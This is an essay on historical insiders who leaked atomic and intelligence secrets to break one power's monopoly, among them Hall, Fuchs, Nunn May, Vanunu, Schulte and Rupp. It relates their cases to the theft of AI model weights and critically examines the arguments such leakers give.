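# Insiders who leak advanced technology to prevent one power's monopoly

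## The atomic monopoly, the people who broke it, and the question for AI

Theodore Hall was an American physicist who worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, New Mexico, during the Second World War. In 1944, the year he turned nineteen, he decided that the United States should not be the only country with the bomb, and he began giving its design to the Soviet Union. Hall was an insider, meaning someone with authorised access to a protected technology as an employee, a contractor or an approved outside recipient. Several other insiders gave Moscow atomic secrets in the same years, though not all for Hall's reason. Their history is relevant to artificial intelligence because the most expensive part of an AI system is a computer file that can be copied.

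The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the bomb with British and Canadian partners, hired Hall from Harvard at eighteen. He reached Los Alamos on 28 January 1944 and learned there what he would be working on, according to The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal*, a magazine account whose author sympathises with him. By that summer the German army was in retreat, and Hall had begun to worry about what an American monopoly would mean after the war. In October, on a visit to New York, he made contact with Soviet intelligence. (The US Energy Department's history of the affair, OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, gives November.)

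### From 1941 to 1950

Moscow had known about the bomb for three years by then. After the discovery of fission in Berlin, any well-read physicist could see that an explosive chain reaction might be possible. According to OSTI, Soviet intelligence learned in September 1941 that the British and Americans were discussing an atomic weapon, almost a year before the US Army set up the district that ran the Manhattan Project. The physicist Klaus Fuchs offered his services to Moscow late that year. In April 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgii Flerov, wrote to warn Stalin because he had noticed that British and American papers on fission had suddenly become scarce.

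American security officers caught some spies during the war but overestimated their success. According to the project's internal history, written in 1944, prompt action had kept any substantial amount of information from getting out. The government declassified the page with this claim only seventy years later (Aftergood, 2014, *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*).

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in the Trinity test in July 1945 and dropped two more on Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, and OSTI describes the device as virtually identical in design to the one at Trinity. The White House announced the Soviet test in September. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and a British court sentenced him on 1 March. The FBI then traced the espionage from Fuchs's courier, Harry Gold, to the machinist David Greenglass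 in June and to Greenglass's brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, in July.

### Monopoly, lead, parity and proliferation

A monopoly is a period in which only one power can use a decisive technology. The American atomic monopoly lasted 49 months, from the first American test to the first Soviet test, based on the dates in The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

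A lead is the time by which the front-runner is ahead of its nearest rival. It can exist before anyone has the technology (the Americans were well ahead in 1944, when nobody had a bomb), and it can outlast the monopoly. A leak shortens the monopoly by reducing the lead. Suppose the front-runner gets the technology at date A and its rival would get it unaided at date B. Without a leak, the monopoly would last B − A. If a leak saves the rival a time *s* and the front-runner's date stays the same, the monopoly lasts B − A − *s*. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted 49 months, so without the spies it would have lasted 49 months plus *s*. Estimates of *s* differ widely.

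Parity, meaning rough equality of usable capability, comes later than the end of a monopoly and may never come. The explosion of August 1949 proved that Moscow had a working design, which is much less than an arsenal. According to The Nation, American war plans of the late 1940s assumed hundreds of weapons by 1951.

Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to more holders. Any leak that ends a monopoly is proliferation, because it creates a second holder, but proliferation can also happen without a leak and after a monopoly has ended, as it did in Britain. The McMahon Act, a 1946 American law, banned the exchange of atomic research, so the British had to develop a bomb without American support, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Alan Nunn May*.

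### The spies and what happened to them

Historians now know of at least four Soviet spies at Los Alamos: Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass and Oscar Seborer. Alan Nunn May worked in Canada for the joint project, and Rosenberg never worked for the project.

Fuchs, who gave the most information, was a German communist who had fled to Britain in 1933. He joined the British bomb programme in 1941 and went to the United States with a team of British scientists in 1943. In the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos he played a major part in developing the implosion bomb, in which explosives crush the core inward, and he passed detailed information on its design to the Soviet Union. He continued spying after he returned to Britain in 1946. A court sentenced him to fourteen years in prison, the maximum, and after his release he moved to East Germany, where he died in 1988, according to *Klaus Fuchs*, an account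 by MI5, the British security service.

Hall carried out experiments for the same implosion bomb, and gave Moscow information about it and about ways to purify plutonium. The Nuclear Museum's *Theodore Hall* adds that he passed on information about the hydrogen bomb after the war, while at the University of Chicago. He provided less than Fuchs, but having a second source let Soviet scientists check each man's reports against the other's. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but he admitted nothing and was never charged. He moved to Cambridge in 1962, worked there as a biophysicist until he retired, and died in 1999.

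The Army sent Greenglass, one of its machinists, to Los Alamos in the summer of 1944, where he too worked on implosion. He passed what he learned to Rosenberg, his sister Ethel's husband. He confessed in 1950 and then testified against both Rosenbergs. He received a fifteen-year sentence and left prison in 1960.

Julius Rosenberg was an electrical engineer who ran a network of like-minded engineers. *A Highly Controversial Case of Espionage* (2018), a summary by the US National Security Agency, credits him with providing weapons-related information but "nothing about the atomic bomb", apart from persuading Greenglass to pass on what he knew. In OSTI's account, Rosenberg also handed Greenglass's material to Soviet intelligence, so the two agencies seem to differ mainly over whether a go-between counts as a source. Julius and Ethel Rosenberg died in the electric chair on 19 June 1953. The evidence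 against Ethel was much weaker than the evidence against Julius.

Nunn May, a British physicist, worked at the Montreal Laboratory from 1943 to 1945. He gave Soviet agents copies of official reports, his own summaries of the research, and small samples of uranium-233 and uranium-235. According to the biographical note in Churchill Archives Centre's *The Papers of Alan Nunn May*, the British arrested him in March 1946, he pleaded guilty that May, and he served less than seven years of a ten-year sentence. He was the first person convicted of passing atomic research to the Soviet Union. He later became a professor in Ghana and died in 2003.

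Seborer is the hardest to assess. He was a soldier trained in electrical engineering who worked on the implosion bomb's firing circuits and helped monitor the Trinity test. He left the United States in 1951, defected the following year with his brother, lived in Moscow under the name Smith, and died there in 2015. A lawyer who had served as his intermediary claimed that Seborer gave the Soviets "the formula for the 'A' bomb". But Soviet intelligence reported in a 1947 message that his group "had hardly been used". In *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, the article that identified him, the historians Klehr and Haynes (2019) point out that he may have worked earlier for Soviet military intelligence, a separate service whose dealings the message would not cover. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The fourth atomic spy* (2021), he knew the firing circuit well but had only a limited view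 of the whole project. On that evidence he probably added little to what Fuchs had already given, but nobody without access to the Russian archives can be sure.

Suspicion also fell on scientists outside Los Alamos. Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist at the Canadian site, defected in 1950. Clarence Hiskey, a chemist at the project's Chicago laboratory, came under suspicion during the war. According to Klehr and Haynes (2023) in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*, the Army called him up and posted him near the Arctic Circle, but did not prosecute him because a trial would have drawn attention to the bomb.

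### Venona

Most of what the public knows about the spies comes from an American effort, codenamed Venona, to read Soviet telegrams. Soviet intelligence officers in the United States reported to Moscow by cable, and the US government kept copies. The officers turned each message into numbers with a codebook, then added random numbers from a one-time pad. The sender and the receiver each had a copy of the pad. The result is unbreakable if no page of the pad is reused, but the Soviet plant that made the pads apparently reused some pages. When two messages use the same random numbers, a codebreaker can cancel those numbers out by subtracting one message from the other.

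The US Army began trying to decode Soviet cables in February 1943. In December 1946 Meredith Gardner, a former language instructor, read part of a 1944 message that listed the leading scientists of the Manhattan Project. The FBI joined in 1948, and in the summer of 1949 investigators concluded that Fuchs was the agent covernamed CHARLES and REST. The codebreakers eventually translated about 3,000 messages. They could read 49 per cent of the 1944 cables from the New York office of the KGB (the Soviet espionage service) to Moscow, but only 1.8 per cent of those from 1942. NSA's *Venona Story* (2019) gives these figures and also lists covernames connected with atomic espionage that nobody has matched to a person, so there may have been more than four spies.

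The FBI could use the decrypts as leads but never in court, so MI5 needed Fuchs to confess. The usual explanation for Hall's escape from prosecution, given in OSTI's *The VENONA Intercepts*, is that he did not confess and the government had too little other evidence. The Nation disputes this. Hall's elder brother Edward was designing rocket engines for the Air Force, which promoted him soon after the FBI interviewed him in June 1951. The magazine infers from this timing that the Air Force wanted the case dropped, but no document in Edward's FBI file confirms it. The official reason for keeping the decrypts out of court, to protect Venona's secrecy, is also weak, because Moscow already knew about Venona from agents including the British intelligence officer Kim Philby.

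The United States published the first Venona translations in July 1995. Until that year the public knew of only two spies inside Los Alamos, Fuchs and Greenglass. The decrypts identified a third, Hall. When a reporter reached him in Cambridge, he would neither confirm nor deny that he had been a spy, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Files Reveal Extent of Soviet Infiltration*. In 1997 he acknowledged that he had thought an American atomic monopoly was dangerous.

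Venona did not uncover everyone. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Canada, exposed Nunn May when he defected with documents in September 1945. An FBI informant inside the American Communist Party passed on the lawyer's story about Seborer in 1955, but the pages about it went unnoticed among the tens of thousands that the FBI released in 2011 until Klehr and Haynes published their article in 2019.

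### Model weights, and a Hall in an AI laboratory

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them, called the architecture. Developers produce the weights through training, in which a computer processes enormous quantities of text or other data and gradually adjusts the numbers to improve the model's output. The architecture is small compared with the weights. Anyone who has the weights, the architecture and enough computing power can run the model.

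Nearly all the expense of a leading AI model is in training it. The research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both leading models at the time. It put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Someone who copies the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. They can also run it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

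A blueprint gives its recipient much less than a copy of an AI model's weights does. Even with the bomb's design, Soviet engineers had to produce plutonium, then build and test the device, and they succeeded four years after the Americans. The spies shortened that work but could not replace it. Copied weights are the finished product, and a rival that already owns suitable computers could run the model soon after receiving them. The leak could therefore save the rival nearly all the time it would otherwise have needed to catch up.

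Leaked model weights have two other disadvantages compared with a bomb design. Someone can learn from a design how to make a better one, but weights do not include the training data, code or staff needed to train a successor. Hall could pass on what he knew about implosion from memory, and an engineer today could do the same with a model's architecture, but the weights of a leading model already ran to terabytes in 2024. RAND expected that size to make unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent.

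RAND researchers took seriously the possibility that future AI models would matter to national security, and they asked how developers could protect model weights from thieves, including states. Los Alamos had guards, vetting and secrecy rules, yet Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass all spied there at the same time, unaware of one another. Most of the Manhattan Project's spies had volunteered. Hall first approached Soviet intelligence about nine months after he arrived, so no check at hiring could have found the contact. If a company or government held an AI model that seemed decisive, some of the people trusted with it might come to see it as Hall saw the bomb. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

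## What a balance-motivated leak is, and what it is not

A balance-motivated leak is an unauthorised transfer of a capability by an insider who aims to stop one power from holding it alone. Theodore Hall is the clearest example, if he described his reasons honestly.

An act is a balance-motivated leak if it meets four conditions. The person must be an insider, which excludes hackers and burglars who get in from outside. Nationality does not matter, so Fuchs was as much an insider as Hall. The transfer must be unauthorised, meaning that nobody with the right to share the technology agreed to it. The insider must pass on a capability, not only news about one. And the insider must be trying to end or prevent a monopoly. Hall began in 1944, when nobody had a bomb, so he was trying to prevent a monopoly.

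A capability is either the technology itself or something that takes the recipient a good part of the way to using it, such as a bomb design, a working program or a model's weights. News is information about the technology: that it exists, how much of it someone has, or what they plan to do with it. The boundary is not sharp. A government that learns a rival's bomb works knows the problem has a solution, which probably saves its scientists some time, but they still have to find the solution themselves.

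The insider's aim is the hardest condition to check, because people often have several motives and may explain them only years later. One way to think about it is to imagine that Moscow had been about to get the bomb first. An insider who cared only about balance would then have had no reason to send Moscow anything, whereas one loyal to Moscow would have kept leaking. An insider's record sometimes includes a similar situation, such as what he did when the two sides were already evenly matched.

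### Whistleblowers, spies and governments

Whistleblowing is the act most similar to a balance-motivated leak. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* defines a whistleblower as someone who justifiably believes that there is serious moral or legal wrongdoing in their organisation, and who passes on information about it to someone they are not authorised to contact, in order to stop it. So a whistleblower can also be an insider acting without permission. But a whistleblower hopes that people will act on the information, for instance by investigating or by voting differently, while a balance-motivated leaker does not need to persuade the public because the leak gives the rival the weapon, or much of it, directly.

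An engineer might think that the monopoly is itself the wrongdoing. She would be blowing the whistle if she told a newspaper that her laboratory was building a decisive weapon, but it would be a balance-motivated leak if she sent the weapon's design to a rival government for the same reason.

Ordinary spies often pass on capabilities too, but they do it for money or because they want the recipient to win. They can end a monopoly just as effectively as Hall. Payment alone is poor evidence of motive, because a spy with strong convictions may also accept it. Loyalty is even harder to separate from a concern for balance. In the Washington Independent Review of Books' *An Interview with Nancy Thorndike Greenspan*, Fuchs's biographer says Fuchs thought communism was the answer and saw nuclear inequality as leaving Russia at America's mercy. Someone who worries about inequality only when his own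 side is behind is at least partly acting from loyalty.

Governments share dangerous technology as well. The French built Israel's reactor at Dimona and supplied the technology for extracting plutonium there, according to the Sunday Times investigation *Revealed* (Hounam, 1986). Glaser and Miller (2011) also discuss this assistance. The assistance was proliferation, but not a leak if the French state approved it. The distinction is less clear when a government may have known about an insider's dealings and let them continue, as with A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer whose network sold nuclear technology abroad.

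A developer that publishes an open-weight model has the right to share it. Publication may have the same effect as a public leak, and the developer may even want to prevent a monopoly, but nobody has broken a trust. The release of Meta's LLaMA weights online in 2023 was a leak because Meta had agreed to give them only to approved researchers.

A monopoly can also end because a rival develops the technology itself, though not always fully independently. When Britain built its own bomb, its scientists who had been at Los Alamos could use what they had learned there.

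### Mordechai Vanunu

Vanunu worked as a technician at Israel's nuclear research centre at Dimona from 1976 to 1985. On 5 October 1986 the Sunday Times published his account and photographs of the centre. Israel had never acknowledged having nuclear weapons. Scientists who studied his evidence for the newspaper calculated that Israel had between 100 and 200, which Hounam described as ten times the previous estimate.

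Agents of Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, abducted Vanunu in Rome, according to the Arms Control Association's *Vanunu Released From Prison* (2004). A Jerusalem court convicted him of aiding the enemy and of collecting and passing on secret information to harm the state's security. He served almost all of an eighteen-year sentence, according to a judgment by Israel's High Court of Justice (2004) on the restrictions he faced after his release.

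Vanunu was clearly an insider acting without permission, but what he passed on was mostly news rather than technology. Frank Barnaby, the British nuclear physicist who had questioned him for the Sunday Times, wrote in 2004 that Vanunu had only "an elementary grasp" of the physics and engineering. Barnaby was supporting Vanunu's petition against the restrictions on him, in a statement quoted in Secrecy News' *Physicists Speak Up for Mordechai Vanunu* (2004), so he had a reason to play down what Vanunu knew. In 1986 he had told the newspaper that Vanunu knew the details of the techniques. But the political scientist Gerald Steinberg, who defended the restrictions, also wrote in Jerusalem Center's *The Vanunu Myths and Israeli Deterrence Policy* (2004) that Vanunu had given away few if any real secrets. Since a supporter and an opponent agree on this, they are probably right, although Israeli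 security officials maintained that Vanunu still knew secrets he had not published.

Vanunu's stated aim does not fit well either. He told Israeli television that the public, the world and the Middle East should know about "such a powder keg" (The Forward, *Israeli Nuclear Whistleblower Says He Does Not Regret His Actions*), and he told the BBC that "it was not about betraying; it was about reporting" (The Irish Times, *Vanunu 'wanted to avert new holocaust in Israel'*). Barnaby remembered Vanunu objecting that Israel's leaders had lied about the programme, which Vanunu found unacceptable in a democracy (reproduced in Scoop, *Israeli court says nuclear hero must remain*).

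None of this is an argument for giving Egypt or Syria the bomb. It could still be an argument against a monopoly, since Israel was the only nuclear power in the Middle East, and Vanunu's lawyers said in 2004 that he wanted to campaign against nuclear arms in Israel and elsewhere. Disarming the holder ends a monopoly as surely as arming a rival does. But Vanunu would have needed public pressure to bring that about, and this is how whistleblowing works. (In a letter from prison in 2000 he also said he was willing to work for foreign espionage agencies. He had been in prison for fourteen years by that time, so the letter is weak evidence of what he wanted in 1986.)

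People also dispute whether Vanunu was a whistleblower. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project and later won a Nobel prize, called him "not a traitor but a whistle-blower" in the Los Angeles Times article *Israeli Who Told Nuclear Secrets Is Championed*. Steinberg's Jerusalem Center article rejects the label because Vanunu never claimed that his employer had broken any law. That objection works only if whistleblowing must concern illegality, and Oxford University Press's definition includes moral wrongdoing. Steinberg also objects that Vanunu tried to impose his private views on an elected government. That charge seems too strong against someone who only gave the public information, but it is serious against an insider who hands over a weapon.

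### Joshua Schulte

Schulte developed hacking tools for the CIA from 2012 to 2016. In 2016 he gave a large archive of them to WikiLeaks, which began publishing material from it in March 2017 under the name Vault 7.

Schulte did pass on a capability. In the press release that Common Dreams ran as *Vault 7* (2017), WikiLeaks claimed that the archive would give its possessor "the entire hacking capacity of the CIA". WikiLeaks also said it was holding back "armed" cyberweapons for the time being, so the public at first got less than WikiLeaks had.

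It is less clear that there was any monopoly to break. Other states had hackers, and so did the US government outside the CIA. According to the same press release, the CIA had built its "own NSA", duplicating an agency that already did this work. The CIA may have been the only holder of particular tools, but it was not the only power that could break into phones.

According to the press release, the source wanted a public debate about the "security, creation, use, proliferation and democratic control of cyberweapons". That aim would be closer to whistleblowing than to balance, and the claim rests on WikiLeaks's word. Schulte denied responsibility when the FBI interviewed him. The judge who sentenced him to forty years in 2024 said he was "motivated by anger, spite and perceived grievance" against colleagues (Neumeister, 2024, *Ex-CIA programmer gets 40 years for passing spy secrets to WikiLeaks*).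 Prosecutors had made the same case at trial, but the jury did not have to decide it because his motive was not legally relevant, according to *A record sentence in the 'Vault 7' leak case*, an analysis by RCFP, a press-freedom organisation.

One piece of evidence suggests a larger political aim. Schulte wrote in a journal that he planned to close embassies and "end U.S. occupation across the world", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*). Prosecutors connected the journal with the "information war" he planned from jail in 2018, two years after the leak. By then he had a new grievance against the government, so the judge's explanation still seems the better one for the 2016 leak.

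### Rainer Rupp

Rupp's stated reason is much closer to Hall's. Rupp was a West German who worked at NATO headquarters in Brussels from 1977 and passed its documents to the Stasi, the East German security agency, which sent them on to Moscow. He says in The Berliner's *Cooling the Cold War* that his goal was "not to win a war but rather to prevent a war". In November 1983, during Able Archer, a NATO rehearsal for nuclear war, he told East Berlin that as far as he could see, NATO was not planning an attack.

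That message was news meant to prevent a war by reassuring Moscow about NATO's intentions, whereas Hall wanted Moscow to be safe whatever America's intentions turned out to be. Rupp also handed over plans for the use of nuclear weapons and descriptions of NATO's alarm systems. The presiding judge at his trial said such information would have been "decisive" if war had broken out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Gets 12-Year Term in Germany* (1994). The material could therefore have helped one side to win, which is hard to reconcile with Rupp's account of his aim. But it was intelligence about NATO's forces and plans, and did not give Moscow a technology that only NATO had.

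Both sides had had nuclear weapons for decades when Rupp began, and he continued until the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. An insider who cared only about balance would have had little reason to do this. Rupp had already worked for the Stasi for eight years when he joined NATO, and he told The Berliner that he had been impressed by the education open to ordinary workers in East Germany. He was an insider in the sense that NATO had given him access, but he was loyal to the recipient before he had anything to give it. (He denied taking money. Prosecutors said that he and his wife had received more than $400,000.)

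It is also doubtful that Rupp prevented a war. According to the Wilson Center's *East German Spying Reveals NATO War Plans*, the Soviet Union and its allies knew from East German agents that NATO's strategy was defensive, but kept acting as though it might be cover for a surprise attack. This suggests that Moscow did not fully believe its spies' reassurance. The historian Miles describes scholars who argue that Soviet leaders never took Able Archer for cover. If they are right, Moscow did not need reassurance that November. Rupp says he has only quoted other people's claims that he averted a war.

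### One rival or everyone

Hall transferred the bomb's design to a single rival government. Schulte's act was a public leak because WikiLeaks published the CIA's files for anyone to read.

The argument from balance fits a transfer to a rival better than a leak to everyone. It assumes that two powers with the same weapon will restrain each other, which requires the second power to have something to lose and the first to be able to identify it. Someone who leaks to everyone cannot choose who gets the weapon. WikiLeaks itself warned, according to Common Dreams, that a loose cyberweapon can reach "rival states, cyber mafia and teenage hackers alike". A criminal gang with the CIA's tools does not restrain the CIA. According to RCFP, American prosecutors have sometimes argued that publishing secrets can do more damage than giving them to a single adversary, because the whole world gets them.

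How far a public leak spreads a capability depends on what else people need to use it. If a newspaper had printed the atomic bomb's design in 1945, only states with large industries could have built one. Running a very large AI model takes a lot of computing power, so a public leak of its weights might help only a few governments and companies at first. Hacking tools require much less, but publishing one can make it useless, because manufacturers can repair the flaw it exploits once they know about it. The monopoly then ends because nobody has the capability.

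A public leak is easier to defend in one respect, because the first holder learns of it along with everyone else and can respond. After a secret transfer, the holder keeps planning as if it were still the only one with the technology, which could be dangerous. A secret transfer also requires the leaker to choose a particular government to strengthen, and Hall chose Stalin's.

### The argument in four premises

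An insider who wants to justify a balance-motivated leak needs to defend four premises:

1. One power's monopoly on this technology is dangerous.
2. A leak would end the monopoly sooner.
3. The world with two or more holders is safer than the world with one.
4. The insider may take this decision alone.

The first three are about consequences, and a little arithmetic helps show how they depend on one another. Assume that the leak only brings forward the date on which the rival gets the technology, by *s* years. During those years the world has two holders instead of one, and afterward everything is as it would have been without the leak. Let *m* be the yearly risk of catastrophe under the monopoly and *d* the yearly risk with two holders. If these risks are small, the leak reduces the total risk by about *s* × (*m* − *d*).

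Suppose an insider thinks *m* is 2 per cent, *d* is 1 per cent and *s* is three years (these numbers are invented). By these estimates, the leak would reduce the risk of catastrophe by about 3 percentage points. If *s* is actually zero, because the rival was about to succeed anyway, the second premise fails and the leak achieves nothing. If *m* is actually 1 per cent and *d* is 2 per cent, the third premise fails and the leak increases the risk by the same amount.

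The third premise implies that a monopoly is worse than the alternative, but the first is still needed to make the benefit of a leak large enough to outweigh its harms, such as the loss of trust between colleagues and the tighter secrecy that is likely to follow. Because *d* cannot be less than zero, the benefit can never be greater than *s* × *m*, so it is small if the monopoly was never very dangerous. The first premise is not sufficient without the third, because two armed rivals can be more dangerous than even a dangerous monopoly.

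The assumption that only the date changes is a strong one. The first holder might respond to a leak by building faster, and a public leak could create a third and fourth holder as well as a second. Either effect would also change the later years, so the insider would have to estimate both.

The fourth premise is not part of the arithmetic. Someone could accept an insider's estimates of *m*, *d* and *s* and still think that the decision belonged to an elected government. Steinberg's objection to Vanunu takes this form. The insider therefore needs a separate reason why one person's estimates should decide the matter for everyone else. This argument for the leak fails if any of the four premises is false, though a leaker might have a different argument, such as Vanunu's claim that the public had a right to know.

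## What the atomic spies gave as their reasons

Hall, Fuchs and Nunn May explained why they had spied at different times and to different listeners. Hall gave his reasons to a Soviet agent in 1944 and to journalists in the 1990s. Fuchs gave his to an MI5 officer in 1950. Nunn May offered one sentence in 1946 and said little more until late 2002, when he was dying. A reason recorded at the time is usually better evidence than one remembered fifty years later, when the speaker knows what happened afterwards. But early statements can be unreliable too. Hall needed Soviet intelligence to trust him in 1944, so he had reason to sound devoted.

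### What Hall said in 1944

Sergei Kurnakov, a Soviet journalist in New York who also worked for Soviet intelligence, met Hall in the autumn of 1944 and asked why he thought it necessary to disclose American secrets for the Soviet Union's sake. According to Kurnakov's report to Moscow that November, Hall replied that no country except the Soviet Union "could be entrusted with such a terrible thing". Since nobody could take the bomb away from the other countries, Hall said, Moscow should know about it and follow the work's progress. Then the Soviet Union would not be "in the position of a blackmailed power" at the peace conference.

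Hall gave two reasons in that answer. The first, fear of blackmail, supports a balance of power, because a country with its own bomb is harder to threaten. The second was trust in the Soviet Union. Taken literally, it implies that a Soviet monopoly would have been the best outcome, and that two countries having the bomb was only second best. Someone who believed this would have had no reason to help Washington if Moscow had been ahead.

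It is hard to know how literally to take Hall's remark. The Russians suspected at first that he was an FBI plant, so he may have told Kurnakov what he thought a Soviet agent wanted to hear. Kurnakov also had reason to present a promising volunteer as loyal. But Hall's politics make the remark believable. Vassiliev's *Yellow Notebook No.1* (2007), a translation of his handwritten notes from KGB files, summarises a cable of 11 November 1944 from New York to Moscow that described Hall as a former member of the Young Communist League.

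The cable also records that handing over the report was the idea of Saville Sax, Hall's friend from Harvard, who was still a member of the League. Sax may have suggested only handing over the document Hall brought with him, or he may have suggested the whole approach to the Russians. If he suggested the whole approach, Hall decided less on his own than he later made it sound.

### What Hall said later

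Hall's wife, Joan, asked him in 1947 why he had done it. As she remembered his answer, he had feared that the United States "might become a very reactionary power after the war" and would use a nuclear monopoly to dictate to everyone else. He had expected the Depression to return once wartime spending stopped, and a Nazi-style takeover to follow. They spoke only three years after the leak, but she published her account 56 years after the conversation, in *A Memoir of Ted Hall* (2003).

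Hall said nothing in public until 1997, when he gave written statements to the journalists Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel for their book *Bombshell*. In one, quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke ‘Monopoly’ in 1944*, he said he had worried about an American monopoly "if there should be a postwar depression" and had planned only "a brief encounter with a Soviet agent" to tell Moscow that the project existed.

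Kurnakov's report contradicts Hall's recollection that he planned only a brief encounter. In it, Hall proposed a series of meetings to keep Moscow informed about the experiments. He told Kurnakov that the principle of the bomb mattered little because everyone already knew it, but that the stage the practical work had reached was important. Later events also favour Kurnakov's version. The Spokesman-Review's *Suspected Spy Tells Story After 50 Years* reported, citing *Bombshell*, that Hall gave Sax a written description of implosion late in 1944 and passed on details of the work twice more in 1945. Hall may have sincerely misremembered his plan as smaller than it was.

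His accounts of how he decided are also inconsistent. Joan Hall remembered him saying that he had argued the problem back and forth in his mind, and had decided he would rather make a mistake that ruined the rest of his life than do nothing out of timidity. But in a 1997 memorandum he wrote that there had been "no big change in deciding to do it" and very little risk to himself.

That memorandum is more open about his politics than the statement for the newspapers. He had believed that socialism had achieved great things in production, education and health care. He had divided the world "simplistically" into good guys, who ranged from Roosevelt's supporters to communists, and bad guys, who were fascists. The leak was meant to close off the chance that the bad guys would win in America, a danger that "probably wouldn't happen anyhow". So by his own account he was insuring against something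 unlikely, which is a weaker claim than saying that an American monopoly was bound to end in disaster. (Whether the danger was real is a separate question from whether he believed in it.)

In a CNN television interview broadcast in 1999, a few months before he died, Hall no longer gave his politics as a reason. He said it was important "that there should be no monopoly", since a monopoly could turn one nation into a menace, as had happened with Nazi Germany. In a radio interview he said he had had no interest at all in helping the Soviet Union. That is hard to believe, because he had told Kurnakov that his generation's fate depended on the Soviet Union. Jackson's obituary of Hall in The Guardian reports both interviews.

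Hall cited the fear of an American monopoly in 1944, as a fear of blackmail, and in every later account. His faith in the Soviet Union, which came first in his answer to Kurnakov, gradually dropped out. He also added a reason he could not have had at the time. He told Albright and Kunstel that without a Soviet bomb the Americans might have used an atomic bomb on China in 1949 or the early 1950s, and that if he had helped to prevent this, "I accept the charge".

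Hall pointed out that other scientists had shared his view, and named Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr, who wanted an understanding with Moscow. But Bohr took his case to Roosevelt and Churchill, and Joseph Rotblat resigned from the project. Their examples show that Hall's worry was reasonable for a physicist in 1944, but do not explain why he acted on it by contacting Soviet intelligence.

### Fuchs's confession

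Fuchs dictated his confession to William Skardon of MI5 on 27 January 1950, then read it and initialled every page. The prosecution read part of it in court that February. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study for the US Congress, reprints that part.

Fuchs said that when he learned the purpose of his war work, he decided to inform Russia and made contact through a member of the Communist Party. He had "complete confidence in Russian policy" and believed that the Western Allies were deliberately letting Germany and Russia fight each other to death. He therefore had "no hesitation" in giving all the information he had.

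The signed extract in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses* also describes how his spying began. At first he meant only to let Moscow know that the project existed. When the Russians asked for details, he agreed to provide them. He thought the worst thing he had done was to give them the principle of the plutonium bomb's design.

This is very close to Hall's story. Both men remembered intending to pass on only news, then passing on technical information that could help build a bomb. Fuchs must have limited himself to news only briefly, if at all. According to a 1987 London Review of Books article by the scientist Max Perutz, at his first meeting with the Russians Fuchs also gave them the critical mass of a uranium bomb (the amount of uranium needed for an explosion) and his own calculations on separating uranium isotopes. Perutz had been in an internment camp with Fuchs in 1940 and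 had not warmed to him.

Fuchs comes closest to an argument from balance when he complains that the Allies wanted Russia and Germany to destroy each other. Russia could expect no mercy from such Allies if they alone had the bomb. That would be a good reason to arm Russia, but Fuchs does not give it. He mentions the complaint to explain why he felt free to hand over everything. The passages that the committee, the National Archives and Perutz quote do not refer to an American monopoly or suggest that the world would be safer with two nuclear powers than with one. His biographer Greenspan does think that nuclear inequality troubled him, and it may have done by 1944. But when he started in 1941, there was no American bomb in sight, and Germany was the power most likely to use one against Russia.

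Fuchs's silence about the balance of power is quite strong evidence that it did not motivate him, because he had good reason to mention it. He was explaining himself to a British officer at the start of the Cold War, and a scientist who had wanted to keep the peace would have seemed more sympathetic than one who had complete confidence in Stalin's foreign policy.

He also had doubts about Russia. He had found the Soviet pact with Hitler in 1939 hard to understand, but he accepted that Moscow was playing for time. After the war he came to disapprove of many Soviet actions and began to select what he handed over, although he could not say exactly when. He still believed that Russia would build "a new world" and that he would take part in it. In prison he told his former superior Rudolf Peierls that he had planned to help the Russians "take over everything" and then explain to their leaders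 where they were going wrong, which is not a plan to balance Russia against another power. Perutz tells this story decades later, so the wording may not be exact, but the confession contains a milder version of the same plan.

### Nunn May and help for an ally

Nunn May's 1946 confession sounds more like Hall's explanation. He said that the whole affair had been extremely painful and that he had done it only as "a contribution I could make to the safety of mankind". This could mean that mankind would be safer without an atomic monopoly, but the phrase is vague and he did not explain it.

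When Alan Nunn May left prison after more than six years, he handed out a typewritten statement saying he had "acted rightly" and had been "wholeheartedly concerned with securing victory over Nazi Germany and Japan", according to TIME's *Unrepentant Spy*. The Nuclear Museum says he also believed he was helping to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy.

His last account, dictated three weeks before he died, is the most specific. An obituary in the NZ Herald quotes it at length. While still in Britain, he had read a secret American report that wrongly warned that Germany might be able to scatter radioactive poison over a large area. He thought this endangered the Russians more than the West, so he contacted their secret service. In 1943, after he moved to Canada, they told him to set up a radio station. He did nothing, partly because the Soviet Union was by then winning and he "did not see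 the point". A Soviet agent approached him again in Montreal in the last year of the war and asked about the atomic bomb. "It seemed to me that they ought to be informed," he said, and he gave them all he could.

The wish to defeat Germany explains the first of these acts well but the last one badly, since by his own account he had thought the tide had turned two years earlier. Japan was still fighting, but the Soviet Union did not need reactor research from Montreal to help defeat it. He seems to have thought that an ally was entitled to know. In the same account, he admitted that he had been a member of the Communist Party.

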